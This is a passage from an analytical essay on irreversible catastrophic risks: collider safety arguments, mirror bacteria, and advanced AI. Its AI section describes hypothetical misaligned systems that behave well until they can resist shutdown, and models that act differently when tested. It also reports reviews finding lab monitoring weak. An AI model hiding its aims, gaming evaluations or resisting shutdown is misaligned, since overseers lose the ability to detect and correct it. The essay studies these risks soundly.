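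Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked physicists whether arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay of such a vacuum. Only 20 of the 105 they contacted replied. Eleven said there was no chance, mostly because they thought natural processes would already have triggered it or the energy needed was too high. Five put the chance at 90 per cent or more, because they thought a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow. The paper gives an average of 18.8 per cent, but the individual answers it lists imply at least 25 per cent, and opinion was too divided for either average to represent the group. A few respondents suggested artificial black holes as a trigger. That now looks less likely to work, because *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse* (2025) finds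 that black holes formed by collapse speed up the decay only weakly.

### Correcting for survival

The anthropic shadow affects the cosmic-ray argument too, since nobody would observe vacuum decay approaching or survive to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that RHIC's safety case had overlooked this problem, when the collider had already been running for five years.

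Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for observer selection by using the date of the Earth's formation. If disasters strike any region at random, once every τ years on average, the chance that a region survives for t years is e^(−t/τ). When τ is short, few regions last long, so most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were 1.1 billion years, an observer would have only about one chance in a thousand of living on a planet that formed this late or later. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that such disasters happen less than about once in a billion years. Using the Brookhaven review's estimate that nature triggers them at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

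Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that most of these disasters would not prevent a planet from forming later. A strangelet would not stay in a gas cloud for billions of years until a planet formed that it could destroy, so the Earth's age is no evidence about strangelets. Kent is right, but the result for vacuum decay still holds, because a bubble would ruin a region whether or not planets had formed there. For the other dangers, Tegmark and Bostrom could also cite the survival of neighbouring planets and very old stars, since we could have survived their destruction and observed it.

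Kent's other objection is harder to answer. The factor of a thousand falls to ten under the Brookhaven review's most cautious assumptions. Anyone who quotes a risk of one in a trillion therefore needs a good argument that the probability of those assumptions being true is far below one in a trillion, and Kent found none.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this kind of worry into a general rule. A safety report estimates the probability of a catastrophe X on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If A stands for "the argument is sound", then X can happen either with A or without it:

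P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

By the definition of conditional probability, this is the same as

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The report gives only P(X|A). Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. Then

P(X) = 10^(−9) × 0.999 + 10^(−3) × 10^(−3) ≈ 1.001 × 10^(−6).

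The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. A more reassuring calculation would hardly lower it, because the risk would still be one in a million if P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe given a sound argument, were zero. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^(−40) for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. That figure assumes the model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong must be far greater.

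A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not an especially pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. Physics may do better, but its theories can also fail. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it.

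The supernova argument for RHIC has about thirty steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error. Even if such an error left only a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the possibility of error would add three in a billion to the risk, which is more than the argument's upper limit of two in a billion per year.

The weak point in this reasoning is P(X|not A), which nobody knows how to estimate. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that its safety case had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people then alive, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15 per cent to stay within that limit. They thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument.

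This seems too cautious for strangelets. Even if the safety argument is mistaken, a disaster would still require all four of the conditions that Jaffe and colleagues listed. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be one in a hundred million. The conditions may not be independent, since one misunderstanding about strange matter could affect several of them, but P(X|not A) can be very small when a disaster requires many unlikely conditions.

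Safety cases are also stronger when their arguments do not share the same weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. This is why the three layers in the black-hole case are strong. Kent warned that theory and cosmic-ray evidence are not fully independent, because interpreting the evidence requires some theory. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* he called for people whose job is to attack the safety case, and Ord and colleagues proposed a similar "red" team that tries to show a danger exists.

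### How small a risk is small enough

The physicists who defended RHIC did not at first compare its risk with any agreed standard. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that an upper limit of about one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error", a phrase it dropped after Kent objected. The CERN physicists' limit was much lower, at two in 100 million over RHIC's ten years, but with six billion people alive it still allowed up to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The leader of CERN's panel thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

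Kent was right to multiply, but the result is easy to misread because the 120 deaths are an upper limit. If current theory is correct, the true number is zero. His own standard was extremely strict. British rules for nuclear waste did not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. Applied to the whole population, the same rule requires a risk of extinction far below 10^(−15) per year, or below 10^(−22) if future generations count equally. It is hard to see how any argument by fallible people could show that a risk is that low.

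In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) returns to the subject and describes a new hazard. He thinks physicists may find a deeper theory beneath quantum mechanics, which might make far more powerful computers possible. In some idealised versions, solving a very hard problem would take little more work than checking the answer. Such computers could greatly strengthen AI. He puts the chance that new kinds of measurement will bring such computing in the medium term at 1 per cent, and gives the same figure for new physical laws connected with consciousness. These are personal guesses, and he admits that many readers will find them high.

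Such a discovery would be a conditional trapdoor at most, since the outcome would depend on how people used it. Kent wants humans to find it soon, while they still design AI systems and can build in safeguards, rather than leave it to AI systems that redesign themselves. Discussing the collider dispute, he says it was naive of CERN's scientists to argue that a risk was acceptable because it was small, or at worst comparable to natural extinction risks. He expects that argument would meet much stronger resistance today.

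If tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are high enough, anyone can justify almost any demand by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises an astronomical reward for your wallet. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) raises the same objection to its own principle that large dangers deserve attention even at low probability, and sets it aside for AI because the probabilities people claim for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. The objection is harder to set aside for colliders. Kent answers that one first needs a credible lower limit on the probability, an upper limit on the impact and a survey of rival hypotheses with equally large stakes. He more or less concedes that his own proposal does not yet meet this test.

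Ord and colleagues considered whether their reasoning would rule out dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They replied that because there is no plausible way it could, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. A danger should therefore count only if there is a specific reason to think that acting is riskier than not acting, a condition that strangelets only just met.

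Another problem is when to stop investigating. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, considers dangers that are mainly gaps in knowledge, with no measured probability. If an ultimate harm can justify any amount of further study, studying any one imaginable disaster could use up all available time and money. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold would prevent this, but Munthe objects that any threshold is arbitrary.

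He suggests looking for an option that is "good enough", such as doing a fair amount of research and then deciding. Doing less research would then be irresponsible, and doing more would be increasingly hard to justify. He admits that nobody has worked out what makes an option good enough, so he slightly prefers the practical rule of fixing a stopping point before the investigation starts. The exact point will be somewhat arbitrary, but a fixed limit helps because people are reluctant both to begin open-ended projects and to end them. Kent similarly proposed in 2003 that society agree on acceptable limits well before any risky experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment join the debate.

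A very unlikely trapdoor should therefore delay an experiment when there is a specific way it could happen and the case for safety depends on a single argument that further work could test. Waiting usually does little harm by comparison, because the experiment will still be possible later. Once several different arguments agree, and the same conditions have occurred many times in nature, further delay achieves very little. By this standard the case for running the LHC was good, while the case for the first atomic test was weaker, because cosmic rays provided no comparable evidence of safety and secrecy kept outsiders from checking the calculation. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at that test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from what they knew.

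## Evidence from biology: engineered pathogens and mirror bacteria

As far as anyone knows, bacteria built from mirror-image molecules have never existed in nature, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of a cell's molecules at once. Biologists therefore have no natural record by which to judge their safety, whereas physicists could defend their colliders by pointing to billions of years of similar collisions in nature. A laboratory might make such bacteria one day, and many of the scientists best placed to try now think nobody should.

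Biotechnology is Bostrom's leading real-world candidate for a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes too easy. Microbes copy themselves, so a small release can do worldwide harm. But an ordinary engineered virus needs hosts, and these run short as people die, recover or keep apart. It might leave enough survivors to rebuild, so it may not be a trapdoor. Mirror bacteria are a stronger candidate for a trapdoor because they might escape most natural controls and persist without a host.

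### Mirror-image molecules and cells

Many biological molecules are *chiral*, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same forms, with right-handed DNA and left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Chemists made the first mirror-image protein in 1992. Mirror molecules are promising as drugs because the body's enzymes, which fit the usual form, cannot easily break them down. In one experiment described by Cooper and Sweere (2026) in *Microbial Primer*, researchers could still detect mirror DNA in pond water after a year, while ordinary DNA lasted a day. Mirror molecules cannot reproduce, so they pose little danger by themselves.

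A mirror bacterium would be a living cell with every chiral molecule reversed. In a flask of suitable nutrients it would behave like its ordinary counterpart, but its molecules would interact poorly with those of other organisms. The viruses that kill most bacteria could not infect it, because its machinery could not read their genes. Single-celled predators might swallow it but would have trouble digesting it.

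The immune system would have similar problems. It first detects bacteria with receptors that recognise particular chiral molecules. Cells then cut up the bacteria's proteins and display the fragments, which helps start antibody production. Antibodies can bind almost any shape, so Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was at first unconcerned. He changed his mind when he looked at the earlier steps, because the body may never make the antibodies if it doesn't detect the bacteria or can't cut up their proteins.

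Some immune defences do not depend on chirality, and Cooper and Sweere think the outcome of a mirror bacterial infection depends on how these defences connect with the impaired ones. Suppose three defences each have a 20 per cent chance of working. If any one can clear the infection, the body succeeds 49 per cent of the time, but if all three have to work in turn, it succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. The nearest human evidence comes from rare inherited disorders that disable one part of the immune system and kill 40 per cent or more of patients despite aggressive treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably impair more parts than either of the disorders they cite. The comparison is imperfect because these patients mostly face germs well adapted to infecting people, and a mirror bacterium would lack working versions of those adaptations.

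The mismatch would also make it harder for the bacterium to feed. It could not use most natural sugars, but it could use some nutrients that have no handedness, which occur in soil, water and living tissue. Cooper and Sweere expect this diet to slow mirror bacteria without starving them. A slow-growing population still increases if its cells die more slowly than they divide. For example, a population whose cells divide every ten days adds about 7 per cent a day. If it loses 5 per cent a day, it doubles roughly every five weeks, but if it loses 8 per cent, it dies out. Much of the scientific dispute is about whether mirror bacteria would multiply faster than they died.

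### Why nobody could recall it

Once mirror bacteria had established themselves in the wild, doctors might treat some patients, but nobody could rid every forest and ocean of the bacteria. Releasing mirror viruses to infect them would not reliably eradicate them either, because the viruses would die back as their hosts became scarce. According to the technical report that accompanied the scientists' 2024 warning, quoted by Micah Hanks of The Debrief, such viruses had "little realistic prospect" of averting the large and irreversible harms.

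Evolution might take a long time to bring mirror bacteria under control. They would be surrounded from the start by food they could not use, so any mutant that could use it would thrive. Natural predators, however, would gain little from evolving the ability to digest mirror cells until those cells were already common.

The risk of mirror bacteria taking hold somewhere would also grow as they spread to new places. If each arrival had an independent 1 per cent chance of taking hold, 300 arrivals would give a 95 per cent chance that at least one did. But if the bacteria could not survive in any natural habitat, the chance would be zero regardless of the number of arrivals.

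Creating a mirror bacterium would not in itself be a strict trapdoor, since people could still destroy the culture. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. That seems too early, because Cooper and Sweere expect the first cell to be fragile and unable to live outside the laboratory. But they also expect later versions to overcome these limits fairly easily, so the first success would still be a serious loss of protection. An established wild population would come much closer to a strict trapdoor.

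### The 2024 warning

The danger attracted little attention until recently. Chemists briefly pointed out the risk in 1992, but the technology then seemed too remote for anyone to study it seriously. In 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. "Everybody thought this was cool", the biologist John Glass recalled in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). Nobody at the meeting specialised in immunology or infectious disease.

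Around the same time, Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, began funding Kevin Esvelt's biosecurity research at MIT, including work on mirror life. In 2022 Esvelt told David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, about his worries, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted other specialists with the same hope, and by 2024 a larger group was asking experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would be an existential threat. None of the experts convinced the group that the claim was false.

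*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Science*, accompanied by a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors included experts on immunology, ecology and plant disease, two Nobel laureates, and researchers who had hoped to make mirror bacteria. Kate Adamala, the first author, had shared a grant to work towards them. These researchers had something to lose by raising the alarm, which makes their change of mind more persuasive.

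"Confronting risks of mirror life" (*Science*, 2024) could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The article gave no probability for this outcome. It estimated that creating such bacteria was at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances.

They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the dangers were not extraordinary. They said funders should refuse to support such work, governments should consider monitoring purchases of the relevant mirror-image materials, and nobody should produce a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They wanted other research on mirror molecules and synthetic cells to continue, since much of it is useful and does not lead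 directly to a living mirror cell.

They argue that safeguards could fail or be bypassed. A laboratory could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but human error or evolution might defeat this safeguard. Even if it never failed accidentally, somebody could deliberately remove it or use the published work to build a version without it. Mirror bacteria could therefore start as a Type-0 danger, created by well-meaning people who misjudge the risk, and later become a Type-1 danger.

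### How strong the case is

Some critics doubt that anyone could make such a cell soon. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Nobody has yet built even an ordinary living cell from non-living parts. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) records some agreement at a British roundtable in January 2025 that mirror organisms were "at least decades away", though participants could not exclude a sudden breakthrough. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimate of ten to 30 years and about half a billion dollars.

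*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) gives the same range of 10 to 30 years almost two years after the *Science* article, so the estimate had not shortened. AI could reduce the time needed, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that current models predict mirror components poorly because they have few examples to learn from. The objection about feasibility is a good reason not to panic, but it does not address the danger of a finished organism.

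The ecological objection is more serious. *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) uses mathematical models in which natural and mirror microbes compete for food. Both can use nutrients that have no handedness, but only the natural microbes have a ready supply of handed nutrients they can use. In some versions, a predator eats only the natural microbes, or immune cells attack the mirror ones. Across a broad range of conditions, scarce food and competition severely limited the mirror population. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* states the result of such modelling more strongly, saying that natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild.

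The models make a global takeover look less likely than the most alarming descriptions suggest. But they cannot rule out every habitat, and a mirror population would need only some suitable ones to become a lasting source of infection. The results also depend on how much food in the environment the bacteria could use and how well they could evolve to use more. Researchers could safely test parts of this by growing ordinary bacteria on mirror-image nutrients.

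Other critics point out that immune systems already encounter some molecules of the opposite handedness. Certain natural bacteria have coats made of right-handed amino acids, and *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* notes that these can provoke antibodies. Mammals are therefore "not completely defenseless", though the antibody response would probably lack much of the usual help from other immune cells. The British roundtable added that whatever helped a mirror bacterium evade the immune system might also make it bad at causing disease, and that nobody knows how these effects would balance.

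Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, ranks the danger from mirror bacteria at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Esvelt replies that nobody has made a serious attempt to refute the basic argument. He is right that doubts about particular steps do not refute it. But the danger could still be improbable, because a chain of plausible steps can have a low overall probability. The evidence supports treating mirror bacteria as a credible trapdoor, though nobody can yet estimate its probability well. Other methods can supply most of the expected benefits, so even a small risk is a good reason not to create mirror bacteria.

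### What funders and governments have done

Scientists responded quickly. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two contributors to the *Science* article later wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. Ireland, writing in July 2026 in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, still knew of no active project.

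The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropic funders have said they will not finance research leading to a mirror microorganism, and UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for clear "red lines" and suggests a dedicated global forum. The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records what the participants said and is not an agreed assessment by the academies.

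None of these steps is a binding ban. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, lists work towards mirror organisms as an example of research with potential for misuse in its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, updated in June 2026. Applicants must show that the benefits significantly outweigh the risks and that suitable safeguards are in place. This is weaker than the outright refusal that Adamala and colleagues wanted, although it is hard to see how such a project could meet the test.

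People who agree that mirror bacteria should not be made still disagree about where research should stop. Adamala would stop before making mirror ribosomes, which would let a cell make mirror proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror bacterium would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop the ribosomes because they might make useful drugs more efficiently than chemical synthesis can. Stopping earlier would leave more obstacles for anyone who broke the rules, but it would also mean giving up more potential medicines.

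GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that public agencies in the United States, China and Europe paid for early mirror biology research, while philanthropies concerned with existential risk have funded much of the effort to warn about it. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which the concerned scientists helped to found, paid for the National Academies workshop. This funding is a reason to want independent checks of the scientists' argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

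In their strategy paper, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues recommend that the United States work with China and promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. The United States would give up little by making this promise, because a weapon that might destroy its owner's crops and people has no obvious military use. This makes restraint easier than it was with nuclear weapons. A state could still pursue mirror life if it believed it could control the organism, and the danger to itself would not deter a group that wanted to cause as much death as possible.

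### Whether AI is removing the barrier of skill

A shortage of practical skill held back past weapons programmes. It also protects against mirror bacteria for now, because even the best laboratories cannot make them, but it matters more immediately for ordinary pathogens. If AI models could replace the help of an experienced colleague, many more people might be able to do dangerous work. In a model like Sotos's, the yearly risk rises almost in proportion to the number of such people, as long as the risk is small.

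AI has helped people a great deal in written exercises. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. The groups were small, and a good score meant only that a plan looked sound on paper.

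*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also did better than experts who had only the internet. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, so more skilful users might have gained more.

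A laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) gave a very different result. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices were randomly assigned to work with AI or with the internet alone. Their tasks together modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. This is a difference of about one person, four against five, which is too small to be meaningful.

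The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial rules out a huge improvement for these novices but not a doubling. Even modest help could matter in a long project, since a 1.4-fold gain on each of three independent steps would make finishing all three about 2.7 times as likely.

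A written test cannot reveal this gap because people only have to answer clear questions. In a laboratory, they have to notice that something has gone wrong, work out why and repeat the step more skilfully, and they have to keep working this way for weeks. Users who describe a problem correctly can get excellent advice from a model, but a novice may not know what to describe.

The result is reassuring about beginners in the summer of 2025. It is less informative about trained biologists, who could do the manual work and might need help only with design or planning. AI models have also improved greatly since then, and machines may take over some of the manual work, much as they did for copying DNA.

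Recent work on proteins shows how quickly design ability is growing. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code, which usually requires specialised biology models. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, though specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026). If each design had an independent 11 per cent chance of binding, 26 designs would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

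A protein that binds to a target is useful for medicine, but it is far simpler than an organism that survives, reproduces and spreads. The experiment is evidence of general design ability, but it still took laboratory work to find out which designs worked. Together, these studies suggest that AI is reducing the shortage of knowledge faster than the shortage of practical skill.

### Whether any defence would last

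One defence is to stop people from getting the materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check the customer. AI design makes this harder because a redesigned protein may do the same job with an unfamiliar sequence. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that existing software missed many redesigned proteins of concern. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of those most likely to work. Screening is worthwhile, but it needs constant updating and fails if buyers can find a company that doesn't screen or make the DNA themselves.

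Surveillance for outbreaks gives people more time to respond to a release, though it can't prevent one. If cases double every four days, detecting an outbreak 16 days earlier means facing one-sixteenth as many cases. For this reason, the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* calls for testing wastewater at British airports. But current methods would miss mirror bacteria because they detect only molecules of the usual handedness. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposes an optical test that might detect them.

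Vaccines can end an epidemic of an ordinary pathogen, but they take time to develop and deliver. The usual mRNA vaccines would not work against mirror bacteria, because human cells would make the encoded proteins with the wrong handedness. *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* reports that fragments of mirror protein could provoke strong antibody responses if they were attached to a carrier and given with an immune stimulant. Mirror images of four approved antibiotics had little or no effect on ordinary bacteria, which suggests that the approved versions would fail against mirror bacteria. Some other antibiotics should still work, but antibiotics usually rely on the immune system to finish clearing an infection, and it might not be able to clear mirror bacteria.

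Air filtration can work even when nobody has identified the pathogen. In a well-mixed room, tripling the rate at which infectious particles leave the air cuts their concentration by two thirds. If a disease spreads only through indoor air and each case infects three other people, this could reduce new infections to about one per case, the point at which an epidemic stops growing. If each case would otherwise infect six people, it would still infect two, and the epidemic would continue to grow. Filters would also catch mirror bacteria, but they cannot protect crops, wild animals or anyone exposed through soil or a wound.

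Several of these defences together could make a catastrophe from an ordinary engineered pathogen much less likely. They would not remove the vulnerability in Bostrom's sense, because the danger would return if people stopped screening orders or maintaining the filters, and a new pathogen might evade the defences. Mirror bacteria would be harder to defend against, since any defence would have to protect the ecosystems people depend on as well as people. For now the most reliable protection is that nobody can make mirror bacteria, but progress on ordinary synthetic cells will gradually weaken that protection, even if everyone working on those cells has good intentions.

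## Evidence from artificial intelligence

Advanced AI could be a technological trapdoor in two ways. A system might escape human control and do irreversible harm, or people might use a system they control to find other trapdoors, such as an easily made pathogen, much sooner than they otherwise would. Both worries are mainly about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built such a system yet, so the evidence consists of arguments, forecasts and tests on weaker systems.

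AI could cause an existential catastrophe without hating people. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, from deliberate misuse, careless organisations and competition that pushes companies to deploy systems too early. They also point out that evidence for one step towards disaster does not establish the others. People live all over the world in very different conditions, so anyone arguing that AI would cause extinction has to explain why nobody could intervene, survive or rebuild. A permanent loss of human influence over the future would also be an existential catastrophe, and it might happen gradually as people handed over more decisions to AI.

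### Whether anyone can assess a machine that does not exist

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi thinks there is no rational basis for this concern. Her colleague Olle Häggström (2026) quotes her in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*. She argues that the fear depends on machines building machines smarter than people, but that nobody can say exactly which operations would achieve this, because anyone who could would already have built such a machine. She concludes that there is no basis for claiming this is likely by 2030.

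Häggström replies that this argument relies on only one fact about superintelligence, that it does not exist yet, and so would dismiss every future technology. By the same reasoning, Rutherford would have been right to call atomic energy "moonshine", and Einstein and Szilard would have had no basis for warning Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in 1939. Häggström adds that trial and error worked well for aircraft because other people could learn from each crash, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might not leave anyone to learn from the mistake.

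He is right that the argument proves too much, because AI that already exists doesn't meet Hattiangadi's standard either. Developers train their models instead of writing out the operations, and they could not have specified in advance how a model would go about writing a program. But she is right that showing a superintelligence is possible does not show when it will arrive. That takes evidence about the pace of progress, and some comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines whether models from the AI company Anthropic could speed up AI research itself. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already.

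### Why obedience might not be enough

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that superintelligence would be dangerous even if it always did what its users wanted. People have good reasons to build AI that understands the world as deeply as possible, but deep understanding gives them power to do harm as well as good. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. An AI company can train its models to refuse dangerous requests. But armed forces, open-source groups and people who object to censorship will want models without those limits, and the techniques for building a safe model also help them build an unsafe one.

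In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) argues that an unrestricted AI model will always be easier to build than a restricted one, because developers can test a model's understanding of reality against the facts, while people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Making one system safe therefore gives little protection, because somebody else will build another without the restrictions. Nielsen compares this to trying to prevent fires by making safe matches. Countries control fire through building materials, alarms and inspections, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014.

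Nielsen's most controversial claim is that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, may increase the danger. A model that does what customers want is easier to sell, so alignment brings in money and speeds up AI development. Dangerous discoveries then arrive sooner, while the institutions that might protect people from them change slowly. Nielsen thinks the possibility that a system could escape control is one case of a broader problem, the power that AI gives to whoever or whatever wields it.

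In an online discussion of Nielsen's essay, one reader objected that AI could be aligned to a principle of not developing technologies that human institutions cannot keep up with. People foresaw the nuclear chain reaction and the dangers of mirror bacteria before anyone had produced either, so a superintelligence should be able to foresee such things too. This would work for systems that follow the principle, but Nielsen is worried about systems that don't.

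A second reader argued that the defences Nielsen prefers give only temporary protection, whereas a truly aligned superintelligence could give lasting protection. This is a better answer, because such a system might stop anyone from building or misusing a dangerous rival. But somebody would have to get alignment right before any unsafe system became powerful enough to resist, and another reader worried about the government or company that would then be in charge. The first reader also noted that AI might not need any new weapon, because if it ran most robots and infrastructure, it could deprive people of what they need to live. Alignment would then protect people from the AI itself, whether or not anyone discovered more dangerous recipes.

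Nielsen makes a convincing case that alignment is not sufficient, but not that it does more harm than good. Suppose loss of control and dangerous discoveries each carry a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If alignment research halved the first risk, it would have to raise the second above about 15 per cent to increase the total. Nielsen doesn't estimate how much alignment research speeds up dangerous discoveries, so we can't tell which effect is larger.

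He admits that the evidence is weak on both sides. He compares the dispute to early twentieth-century climate science, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about carbon dioxide because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. Arguments about superintelligence still rely on simple models, and better ones may not settle the dispute, since nobody can predict in detail what a much more intelligent system would do.

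### When only a trigger is missing

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) examine the other danger, loss of control, in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They expect society will probably enter a "state of vulnerability" unless people carefully manage the pressures towards it. In this state, AI systems have enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could acquire them without help. All that is missing is a catalyst, which could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Companies and governments would create this state by giving more capable systems more freedom in places such as power grids and the armed forces.

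Stix and colleagues think society would then be highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. Even if researchers solved alignment, they could not guarantee that no system would ever malfunction. A society in a state of vulnerability would therefore have to hold that state in "a condition of perennial suspension" by limiting what systems may do, testing them before use, monitoring them and keeping emergency plans ready.

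That makes the state of vulnerability a conditional trapdoor rather than a strict one, because people can still prevent the catastrophe. But the safeguards have to work for as long as the systems remain in use. For humanity to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years, the yearly chance of a fatal failure could be no higher than about one in 10,000.

Misalignment could come closer to a strict trapdoor than a malfunction would. Malfunctions happen whether or not a system has enough power to do serious harm, so people may see early ones and learn from them. A misaligned system that understood its position might behave well until it had enough access to resist a shutdown. The catalyst would then be present before the state of vulnerability began, and people might have no safe period in which to notice the danger and respond.

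The argument is weaker on how bad the result would be. Stix and colleagues use "loss of control" both for human extinction and for disasters that people could contain at great cost, and they deliberately give no probabilities. Even if some loss of control is almost inevitable, humanity might recover from it. Their argument gives good reason to expect a lasting hazard, but showing that the hazard is a trapdoor requires the further steps that Sienicki and Sienicki ask for.

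### What tests of current systems can show

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk as of July had been low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

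Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, though it made no redactions.

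A model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that models have hidden abilities or that their behaviour changes suddenly as they get larger. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has made a model trustworthy or only taught it to do well on the tests.

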